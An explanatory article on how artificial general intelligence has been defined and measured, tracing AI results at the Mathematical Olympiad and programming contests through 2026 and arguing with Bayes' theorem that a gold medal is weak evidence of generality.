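# How Artificial General Intelligence Is Defined and Measured, and Why One Milestone Does Not Settle It

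## What artificial general intelligence has been taken to mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one job or a handful. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. Researchers agree on little beyond this broad definition. They differ over which tasks count, which people a system should be compared with, and whether it must do the work or only be capable of it. Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind remarked in *Levels of AGI* (2023) that a hundred AI experts would probably offer a hundred related but different definitions.

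What counts as evidence of AGI depends on how it is defined. Someone who thinks of AGI as the ability to do people's jobs will want to see a system do those jobs, while someone who thinks of it as quick learning will want to see how the system handles something new. Two people can therefore agree on every test score a system has received and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

### The history of the term

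The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud about military technologies. In the passage that Morris and colleagues quote, he described machines that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could be used in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind.

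The term spread from a second, independent coinage. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recounts that around 2002 he and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin were looking for a title for a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it "lacked a certain pizazz", as he recalled in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), but nobody had a better idea. He learned of Gubrud's article only years later. The dates are a little uncertain. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates the coinage to 2001 and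 the book to 2007, while Goertzel dates the book to 2005.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using the term "strong AI", which Goertzel disliked because it implied that every existing system was "weak" and because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. The name "artificial general intelligence" also recalled the *g* factor, the general ability that psychologists take IQ tests to measure. Goertzel admitted that "general" was an overstatement, since every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. The book's definition, which did not mention economic value, required a degree of self-understanding and self-control, skill at varied complex problems, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was built.

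In those years only a small group of researchers used the term, and they were pursuing an ambition that most of the field had dropped. Goertzel told Musser, for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026), that people took anyone who talked about building thinking machines for "a nutcase". Companies then adopted the term. OpenAI put AGI into the Charter it published in 2018, and for some years the word even had contractual force. If OpenAI had declared that it had reached AGI, its partner Microsoft could have lost part of its rights to OpenAI's models and products, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026). The two companies removed the clause in April 2026, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. They also dropped the independent panel that was to rule on any such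 declaration.

Since then no contract between the two has required anyone to say what AGI is. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and suggested that the AGI era had begun, reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered that AGI was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, the columnist Siegler (2026) mocked the reply as a sign that the term now belongs to marketing. Its meaning has drifted, though. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say AGI today mean what he would call superintelligence, an intellect well above the human one, while others are asking whether the machine is conscious. The early researchers had kept these ideas separate. Goertzel called the human level "an arbitrary point" on the way to something higher.

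### Performance over all environments

The most abstract definition in the literature does not refer to humans. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions of human intelligence from psychologists and other experts and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed this definition as a formula.

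$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the agent being tested. Formally, the agent is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. $\mu$ stands for an environment, which may be a game, a puzzle or any other task. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the agent is doing. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will come up heads, sees the result, and earns a dollar if it guessed right.

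$E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is a weight that halves with each extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has about one millionth. The agent's universal intelligence, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the sum ($\sum$) of weight times expected reward over every environment in $E$.

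Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally in a finite sum. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting on the basis of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. A candidate asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers exactly and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection is fundamental because different weights could change how the measure ranks the same agents.

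The formula does capture breadth. Deep Blue gets a very high reward in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight because chess is complex, and Deep Blue gets little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter show that it would rank below a trivial learning program that only keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation.

The measure cannot settle whether a given machine is AGI, for two reasons. First, it does not specify a human-level score. Legg and Hutter did not know how a person would score, and they wondered whether a brain so specialised for human senses would do much better than some learning algorithms. Second, nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute $K$ in general. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to approximate the score and conceded that building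 a practical test on the measure "is not straightforward".

### Human cognition, paid work and learning

Most other definitions compare machines with people. Legg and Goertzel popularised the plainest one, which Morris and colleagues give as a machine "able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do", where "cognitive" means non-physical. This definition is close to ordinary usage and vague in the same way, because it doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

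Several writers have tried to tighten the definition. Murray Shanahan, in a 2015 book, required that a system be able to *learn* as broad a range of tasks as a human can, so a large stock of ready-made skills would not be enough. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims for current AI, added "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". He also proposed five tests: understand a film, understand a novel, cook in an arbitrary kitchen, write a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. A single system would have to pass at least three of them, according to *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025).

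Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig used a looser requirement. In 2023 they argued that large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, were already AGI because a single model could discuss almost any subject and do tasks it had not been specifically trained for. Morris and colleagues replied that a model must also be reliable. In their view, a model that can write code but often gets it wrong is not yet general in a useful sense.

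OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economic performance rather than cognitive ability, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Each part of this definition makes it more demanding. The system must work largely on its own, outperform people where the cognitive definition requires only that it match them, and do so over most of the work that people pay for. However, the definition also suggests a possible measure, economic value.

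Morris and colleagues saw two drawbacks to defining AGI by economic value. Some abilities that people count as intelligence, such as emotional understanding or artistic creativity, have no clear price. Such a definition also seems to require that someone put the system to work, and law, custom or caution may keep a capable system out of jobs it could do. OpenAI has not used the same wording everywhere. A 2024 copy of its page *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither autonomy nor work.

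In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", or roughly how little experience and built-in knowledge a system needs to become good at something new.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine such definitions and concluded that a single threshold did not suit the concept. They modeled their scheme on the levels of driving automation, which let engineers and regulators discuss partly self-driving cars without first agreeing on what a fully self-driving car is. They classify a system by what it can do, not how it does it, so consciousness and human-like understanding are not required. The system must have the potential to do a task but need not be in actual use in the economy. It must also be able to learn new skills and recognize when to ask for help. The ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general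 but is not required.

The scheme has two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks it does at that standard. The table gives the thresholds, with the examples Morris and colleagues chose in 2023.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | human workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
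| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none yet |
| 4, Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet |

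The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the one it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots of September 2023 as Competent at short essays and simple code but Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, which made them Emerging AGI overall.

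Performance and generality have to be kept separate because a system can have much of one and little of the other. Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which does arithmetic better than anyone alive and can do nothing else, with the first language models, which could attempt almost anything but did much of it badly. The DeepMind ranking leaves out the calculator, since Morris and colleagues do not count it as AI, but it includes Stockfish, a program that plays chess better than any human and does nothing else. Many disputes about AGI are between one party looking at performance and another looking at generality.

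The older definitions also fit into these levels. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition corresponds to Emerging AGI, Legg's and Shanahan's correspond best to Competent AGI, and OpenAI's matches Virtuoso AGI, two levels higher. This explains how a company and its critics can both use the term "AGI" and mean very different machines. OpenAI includes autonomy in its definition, but *Levels of AGI* puts it on a separate scale, running from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts independently, because people may prefer to keep a very capable system under close control.

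The scheme defines performance much more exactly than generality. Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks that make up the general column, and they hesitated to say what share of them a system must pass, guessing only that it is very high but below 100 percent. They proposed that a system should not be called AGI if there are several tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. Showing that a system is AGI would require a large, constantly renewed set of tests, which they described but did not build.

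According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the DeepMind scheme allows a system to be classed only as narrow or general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they proposed several grades of generality, one of which is success across the majority of human cognitive domains. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the DeepMind scheme with making generality explicit but objects that there is no procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests, and that both remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the scheme, which also builds the systems to be graded.

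### One system under several definitions

Suppose a language model proves theorems and writes software better than 99 percent of professionals. Its answers on most other subjects are sensible but unremarkable. It retains nothing after a session ends, has no body, and controls no machinery.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would call the model AGI because it meets their standard of breadth. On the DeepMind levels, it is a Virtuoso at mathematics and coding, but its overall level depends on its other skills. It is Competent AGI if it beats the median skilled adult at most other cognitive tasks, and Emerging AGI if it doesn't. The model's forgetting complicates this rating, because the general column requires the ability to learn new skills but the table doesn't specify how long a new skill must last. A model that learns a card game in the morning and has forgotten it by the afternoon meets the requirement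 only on a generous reading.

The model does not qualify under a stricter version of the cognitive definition. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory and learning, and hold that a system that lags behind people in even one does not match the generality of human intelligence. Under Chollet's definition, proving the theorems does not count in itself, because the definition is based on how the model acquired its skills.

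The model passes Marcus's tests of programming and converting proofs but fails the cooking test. It needs only a decent grasp of a film or a novel to reach three out of five, so, oddly, it could qualify as AGI without being able to cook.

Under OpenAI's definition the answer is probably no, though it depends partly on what counts as work. If work includes nursing, building and cooking, a model with no body cannot do a large share of it. Morris and colleagues doubted that OpenAI meant to include physical labour, because it had closed its robotics division in 2021. But mathematics and programming are a small part even of office work, and a model that keeps no memory from one day to the next would struggle to be "highly autonomous" on a project that lasts for months.

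The Legg–Hutter measure gives an agent a score but sets no threshold for general intelligence. Lacking a body does not lower a model's score, because actions in the framework are only symbols. Forgetting can lower it. One of Legg and Hutter's environments rewards an agent only when it does the opposite of what it did last time, and a program that cannot connect its current action with its previous one never learns the pattern. A model that remembers only within a session would learn this pattern, but would lose reward in environments where the pattern appears only over many sessions.

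Most of these verdicts disregard the lack of a body because they treat cognitive and physical tasks as separate. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that anyone can separate them. Someone cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, for example, has to recognise objects, plan, remember what is in the oven and adjust, which all look like cognition, but does most of this by moving about and handling things. Morris and colleagues allowed that a system might need physical experience to gain the knowledge of the world that some cognitive tasks require. Burnell and colleagues, from the same company, later included control of a body or a robot in their taxonomy of cognitive abilities. If Mitchell is right, definitions based on "all cognitive tasks" have no clear boundary, and a system could not meet them without acting in the physical world.

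### The vocabulary of testing

Researchers need tests to apply any of these definitions to a real system, and six terms come up whenever they discuss such tests.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A *human baseline* is the set of scores that a stated group of people achieved on the same tasks under the same conditions. The choice of group can change the result. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, while Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A model that answers questions on contract law could score far above the median of the representative sample but below the median of the skilled adults, who would be lawyers.

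*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it does. Burnell and colleagues point out that if a system is allowed to search the internet during a test of its memory for historical events, the test measures its ability to search. *Contamination* is the presence of test items or their answers in a system's training data, the material from which it learned. A high score may then show recall rather than the reasoning the testers wanted to measure. The usual precaution is to keep the test items private. *Saturation* is the point at which the best systems score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them.

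A *harness* is the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and retries during a task. The same model can score very differently in two harnesses, so it is hard to tell whether a score reflects the model's ability or the harness's. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model with a gain from the harness to concluding that a person has become more intelligent because they were given a calculator. They nevertheless advise testers to judge the whole system, including built-in tools, because that is what people use, and to give human participants the same tools. On that view, a harness that saves the forgetful mathematician's notes at night and returns them in the morning would partly make up for its lack of memory, because the notes would count as part of the system.

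## Competition results, from chess to the Mathematical Olympiad

Long before anyone built tests that covered many abilities, researchers looked for a single task that only a generally intelligent machine could do. People who play chess very well can usually also plan, learn and reason about other things, so researchers reasonably expected that a machine would need the same abilities to play well. They later called a task "AI-complete" if doing it would require solving the whole problem of human-level AI.

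Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of this kind, the imitation game, in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The judge may ask about anything, so the machine needs to handle more than one subject. Chess was a much narrower test, but three of the field's founders, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort.

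Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by 3½ points to 2½, largely by examining some 200 million positions a second. Go has far too many possible moves for that approach, but in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned which moves were promising from records of human games and then from games against itself, but like Deep Blue, it could play only one game.

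Programmers could spend years preparing for chess and Go because the rules never change, but a mathematics contest sets new problems every time. The organisers of the AIMO Prize, a fund for AI that can solve Olympiad problems, suggested that their prize "could represent a new Turing Test", and noted that half of all winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in their youth. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* went further and treated beating humans at mathematics as the last fundamental step for AI.

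### The format of the Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, first held in 1959. Each country sends up to six contestants, who must be under 20. According to its *Regulations* (2025), contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a time limit of four and a half hours. They work alone and may bring only writing and drawing instruments, such as rulers and compasses. The problems draw on school-level mathematics and should not have appeared in any other competition.

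One example is the first problem of 2025, reproduced in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025). A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to the horizontal axis, the vertical axis or the diagonal *x* + *y* = 0. A set of *n* different lines, where *n* is at least 3, must together pass through every point (*a*, *b*) whose coordinates are positive whole numbers adding up to at most *n* + 1. Contestants must find how many of the lines can be sunny. The answer is 0, 1 or 3, however large *n* is. A contestant can guess this by drawing small cases, but most of the marks are for proving that no other number is possible.

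Each problem is worth seven points, so the maximum is 42. The leaders of the contestant's team and coordinators provided by the host country mark every script independently, then meet to agree on a score. They use marking schemes that the jury of team leaders approved before the contest. At most about half the contestants receive medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold.

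The jury sets the medal boundaries after the marking, and they vary with the difficulty of the papers. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results* list gold boundaries of 24 points in 2021, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. A system that scored 30 would have won gold in 2024 and silver in 2025.

### The Grand Challenge and the forecasts

Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, announced the IMO Grand Challenge in September 2019 (de Moura, 2019, *IMO Grand Challenge*). Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. The aim was to build an AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). To avoid arguments over marking, the organisers proposed special rules under which the AI would receive each problem written in Lean and return a proof in Lean that the software could check within ten minutes.

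Mathematicians did not expect a quick success. In a 2020 article on the challenge, Quanta Magazine used Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes to show what machines lacked. The proof is simple once you have the idea of multiplying all the known primes together and adding 1. "You cannot get computers to get that idea," said Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who worked on the challenge.

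The AIMO Prize followed in November 2023 with a $10 million fund. Renshaw (2023), in *AI Math Olympiad Prize*, wrote that it differed from the Grand Challenge mainly in that both the problems and the solutions were to be in ordinary mathematical language. Under the rules, an AI reads the same text as the students, and a panel of experts marks the solutions it writes.

The best-known forecast was a bet between two writers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagreed about whether AI would advance gradually or in sudden jumps. In February 2022 Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would win gold at an IMO by 2025, and a 4 percent chance that it would solve the hardest problem on a paper, according to *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the prediction market Manifold. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold above 16 percent. They bet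 reputation instead of money. If Yudkowsky won, he would gain one "bit" of credit because he had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had. An observer who had trusted the two men equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much.

Both men thought gold unlikely, but bettors on Manifold were more optimistic. A commenter on Christiano's post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, said they had bet the market down from 58 percent to 40. The terms were also loose, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had used the Grand Challenge definition and meant an AI built before that year's contest. Christiano later said on the market's page that he hoped they would settle the bet on whether "an AI built before the IMO is able to get a gold".

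### 2024: a silver-medal score with Lean

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together formed the first system to come close to a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024 they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold.

AlphaProof worked in Lean, software that rejected any candidate step that did not follow. The program could therefore search through huge numbers of possible proofs and learn from the successful ones without a person checking them. AlphaGeometry 2 dealt with geometry. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaGeometry 2's predecessor as using a language model to guide a symbolic engine, a program that derives new facts from given ones by fixed rules.

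The conditions were easier than the students' because people first translated the problems into formal language by hand and the time limits did not apply. One problem took minutes and the others took up to three days, according to DeepMind's announcement, quoted in Willison (2025), *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Mathematicians Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, chair of that year's problem selection committee, marked the solutions by the IMO's rules.

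### 2025: two gold-medal scores in ordinary language

A year later, at the contest on Australia's Sunshine Coast, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, the minimum for a gold medal. Both were language models that read the official problem texts and wrote their proofs in English. Neither used Lean, the internet or any other tool, and both kept to the students' time limits. Both solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6. By Willison's figures, only six of the 630 students solved problem 6 completely, while 55 earned some points and 569 got none.

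OpenAI used an unreleased experimental model. Its researcher Alexander Wei called the model general-purpose and credited the result to new methods of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and to more computation while the model worked on a problem. His colleague Noam Brown said it could work on a problem for hours, while OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1 had worked for seconds. The result surprised Wei too, because in 2021 he had forecast that by July 2025 the best AI would score 30 percent on MATH, a benchmark of much easier high-school competition problems.

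DeepMind used a version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which the model explores several solutions at once and combines them. It prepared the model more directly for the contest, giving it extra training on theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions to earlier problems, and general hints on how to approach IMO questions.

The two companies differed most in who marked the proofs. OpenAI did not take part officially. Three former IMO medallists marked each of its proofs and had to agree on the score. DeepMind submitted its proofs to IMO coordinators, so *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes only DeepMind's result as officially certified. In a statement quoted by Dawn (2025), IMO president Gregor Dolinar confirmed DeepMind's 35 points and said the graders had found most of its solutions easy to follow.

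People at the contest disputed how official this marking was. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes representatives of AI companies walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to mark scripts on the spot. No formal rules governed the companies' participation, and normal marking involves confidential schemes, team leaders and discussion among the coordinators for each problem. The blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) called any claim of official grading a misrepresentation "at best", since consulting a few individual coordinators does not amount to going through the approved channels. Dolinar gave only a limited assurance, saying in a statement quoted in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computing power used and any human involvement. The marks are easier to check, because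 both companies published their proofs.

Publicly available models did much worse. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on newly released competitions to avoid contamination, found that every model it ran on the 2025 IMO scored below 40 percent, or under 17 points, when a bronze medal required 19. However, Moshkov and colleagues point out that Huang and Yang reached the gold level with publicly available models by adding a harness that repeatedly checked and corrected the proofs.

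Under Christiano's preferred wording of the bet, Yudkowsky would win on the two scores. The results did not meet the Grand Challenge's proposed rules, which required proofs in Lean.

### The 2025 programming final

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams. At the 2025 World Finals, each team of three students shared one computer and had five hours to try to solve 12 problems, as *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) explains. A team got credit for a problem only if its program passed every hidden test. The marking is automatic, so the argument over graders at the IMO could not arise in the same form.

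OpenAI entered a system of general-purpose reasoning models under the same five-hour limit, and announced in September 2025 that the system had solved all 12 problems. It solved 11 on the first attempt and needed nine attempts for the other. The best human team solved 11, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10.

### 2026: perfect scores in Shanghai

In July 2026, 666 students sat the IMO in Shanghai and seven earned a perfect score of 42. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) lists the medal boundaries as 29 points for gold, 23 for silver and 16 for bronze. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, then announced that their systems had also scored 42. Huawei's system was called Celia. Xiaohongshu, a social media company known in English as RedNote, used dots-note-3.0, the lightest of a family of three language models, according to Chen's *RedNote’s AI model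 is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026).

This time companies had to follow a procedure, receiving the problems only after the students had sat the papers and submitting solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu stated that the rules strictly prohibited human help and that the solutions went to the IMO's organisers for grading. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) attributes both scores to the companies, not the organisers. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that the organisers graded both systems, but it quotes only Xiaohongshu on this point. The perfect scores are therefore best treated as plausible company claims.

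The best-documented entry is from the chip-maker NVIDIA. Moshkov and colleagues, who built it, report that official IMO graders gave it 30 points, one above the gold boundary. It solved four problems completely and earned one point each on problems 3 and 6. A member of the British team won gold with almost the same scores, getting nothing on problem 3 and 29 points overall.

NVIDIA's system used three versions of one language model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, without Lean, tools or internet access. For each problem, they wrote 384 attempted proofs, using eight sets of instructions to vary their approaches. Two of the versions then each judged every attempt eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if they judged it complete and correct all 16 times. If none passed, the models rewrote the most promising attempts using the criticisms and judged them again, for up to eight rounds. Finally, all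 three versions scored the surviving proofs as an IMO marker would, and the system submitted the one with the highest average score.

All six submissions were ready within 100 minutes and did not improve in the remaining hours. The run took about 4,800 hours of processor time on NVIDIA's GB200 chips. The system's own judgments implied a total of about 32 points, and a separate panel of AI models that marked the proofs afterwards gave roughly the same score. Both gave too much credit on problems 3 and 6. When the team left the system running past the deadline, it found a better answer to problem 6, which independent mathematicians unofficially gave four points out of seven.

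This overmarking matters for other results from 2026, because several relied on AI graders. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI and said all four scored 42. According to Jurnalul, AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude did the marking.

*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), written by the developers of the AutoFyn harness for long tasks, tested five models on the problems. Each proof received seven points if it was complete and none otherwise. A different AI model audited each proof, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems. The weaker models failed problem 3 in all 18 of their runs across the two agent harnesses compared, but the choice of harness still made a large difference to some of their scores. The Chinese model GLM 5.2 averaged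 20.7 points, a bronze-medal score, in its maker's own coding agent and 32.0, a gold-medal score, in AutoFyn.

Formal proof also returned in 2026. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that solved all six problems in formal versions written by Axiom Math. The system also earned full marks on the 2026 problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics (600 points), a programming contest for school students, and the International Physics Olympiad (30 points).

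The table sets the main results beside the human scores.

| Contest | System | Score | Method and conditions | Markers | Human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28/42 | Lean and a geometry engine; people translated the problems; up to three days | Gowers and Myers | gold from 29; 58 of 609 won gold |
| IMO 2025 | OpenAI experimental model | 35/42 | ordinary language; contest time; no tools | three former medallists | gold from 35; 72 of 630 won gold; five scored 42 |
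| IMO 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35/42 | ordinary language; contest time; no tools | IMO coordinators | as above |
| ICPC 2025 | OpenAI reasoning models | 12/12 | programs; five hours | hidden tests | best team 11/12 |
| ICPC 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10/12 | programs; five hours | hidden tests | best team 11/12 |
| IMO 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42/42 (company claim) | submission deadline | IMO organisers, according to Jurnalul | gold from 29; seven of 666 scored 42 |
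| IMO 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42/42 (company claim) | submission deadline; no human help | IMO organisers, according to the company | as above |
| IMO 2026 | NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30/42 | ordinary language; contest time; no tools | official IMO graders | as above |
| IMO 2026 | Claude Fable 5 in AutoFyn | 6 of 6 solved | run after the contest; no partial credit | an AI auditor, with three former medallists reviewing | as above |
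| IMO 2026 | Humanize Olympiad Agents | 6 of 6 solved | formal versions of the problems; no partial credit | the developers' own evaluation | as above |

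## What a competition result can and cannot show

When a student wins gold at the IMO, people also expect the student to be able to follow a lecture, learn a new subject and keep working on a problem for a month, although the contest tests none of these abilities. People who hoped a gold medal would signal AGI made the same inference about machines. Whether the inference holds for machines depends largely on how often a system without general ability could win.

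### The arithmetic of the inference

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much a gold medal should change the probability that an AI system is general. In an example with invented figures, 100 of 1,000 systems have general ability (human-level ability at most cognitive tasks) and 900 are narrow, so a system picked at random has a 10 percent chance of being general. If general systems win gold 95 percent of the time and narrow ones 5 percent, 95 general systems and 45 narrow ones win. A winner then has a 95 in 140 chance, or about 68 percent, of being general. If narrow systems win 60 percent of the time, 540 of them win, and the chance falls to 95 in 635, or about 15 percent.

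In symbols, with $G$ for a general system, $N$ for a narrow one and $M$ for a gold medal:

$$P(G \mid M) = \frac{P(M \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(M \mid G)\,P(G) + P(M \mid N)\,P(N)}$$

The table adds two more cases and the estimates after a failure.

| Chance that a narrow system wins gold | Estimate after a gold medal | Estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 35% | 0.7% |
| 60% | 15% | 1.4% |
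| 95% | 10% | 10% |

As narrow systems get better at the contest, a gold medal weakens as evidence of generality much faster than a failure weakens as evidence against it. In the last row, narrow systems win as often as general ones, so the result doesn't help tell them apart.

The 95 percent assumed for general systems is generous, because it presupposes that a machine with general ability would also be exceptionally good at mathematics. Almost everyone has general intelligence in the ordinary sense but would score close to zero at the IMO. If general systems won gold only 30 percent of the time and narrow ones 60 percent, a gold medal would lower the observer's estimate that the system is general from 10 percent to about 5.

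In 2020, when mathematicians doubted that a computer could find even Euclid's idea about primes, it was easy to defend an estimate of about 5 percent for the chance that a narrow system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Then, in 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which could only do mathematics, came within a point of gold. A year later, the start-up Harmonic published computer-checked proofs of five of the six problems, as the mathematician Emily Riehl noted in Scientific American, although systems of this type needed specially written versions of the questions and took days. A commenter in the forum thread *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* argued that a general intelligence could solve such problems, but that solving them didn't require one. Chess, too, was once supposed to be the core of human intellect, until the specialized computer Deep Blue mastered it. The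 gold medal had therefore become much weaker evidence of general intelligence before any AI system reached the score.

### Epoch AI's analysis of the 2025 problems

How much a medal shows about an AI system also depends on that year's problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, argued before the 2025 contest that "medals are a fickle metric". The cutoff for gold depends only on the students' scores, but the problems that are hard for students differ from those that are hard for AI systems. If a year's problems are hard for students but well suited to AI, a system can win gold without doing anything new.

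Epoch AI held that, beyond careful work and background knowledge, the harder IMO problems require abstraction (deriving general truths about the subject), creativity (coming up with something new) and depth (a long chain of steps). AlphaProof had used depth alone to solve the last problem of 2024, which almost no student managed. The problem asks for a proof that any function with one stated property also has another. A person would build up intermediate facts about such functions, but AlphaProof applied the stated property repeatedly in a tedious case-by-case analysis. It failed on two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, where contestants had to see a deeper structure and could not reach an answer just by working through many steps.

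Epoch AI wrote down in advance what each outcome would mean. A medal for a language model would show that such models were getting better at proofs, but only a creative solution would suggest progress towards wider usefulness. Epoch AI gave a 70 percent chance that AlphaProof would win gold, provided DeepMind published a result, and a 60 percent chance that some language model would solve three problems. It gave only a 5 percent chance that a language model would produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or problem 6, normally the hardest on each day's paper. DeepMind entered Gemini instead of AlphaProof, so nobody could check the first forecast. The language models did better than Epoch AI had expected, solving five problems, including problem 3.

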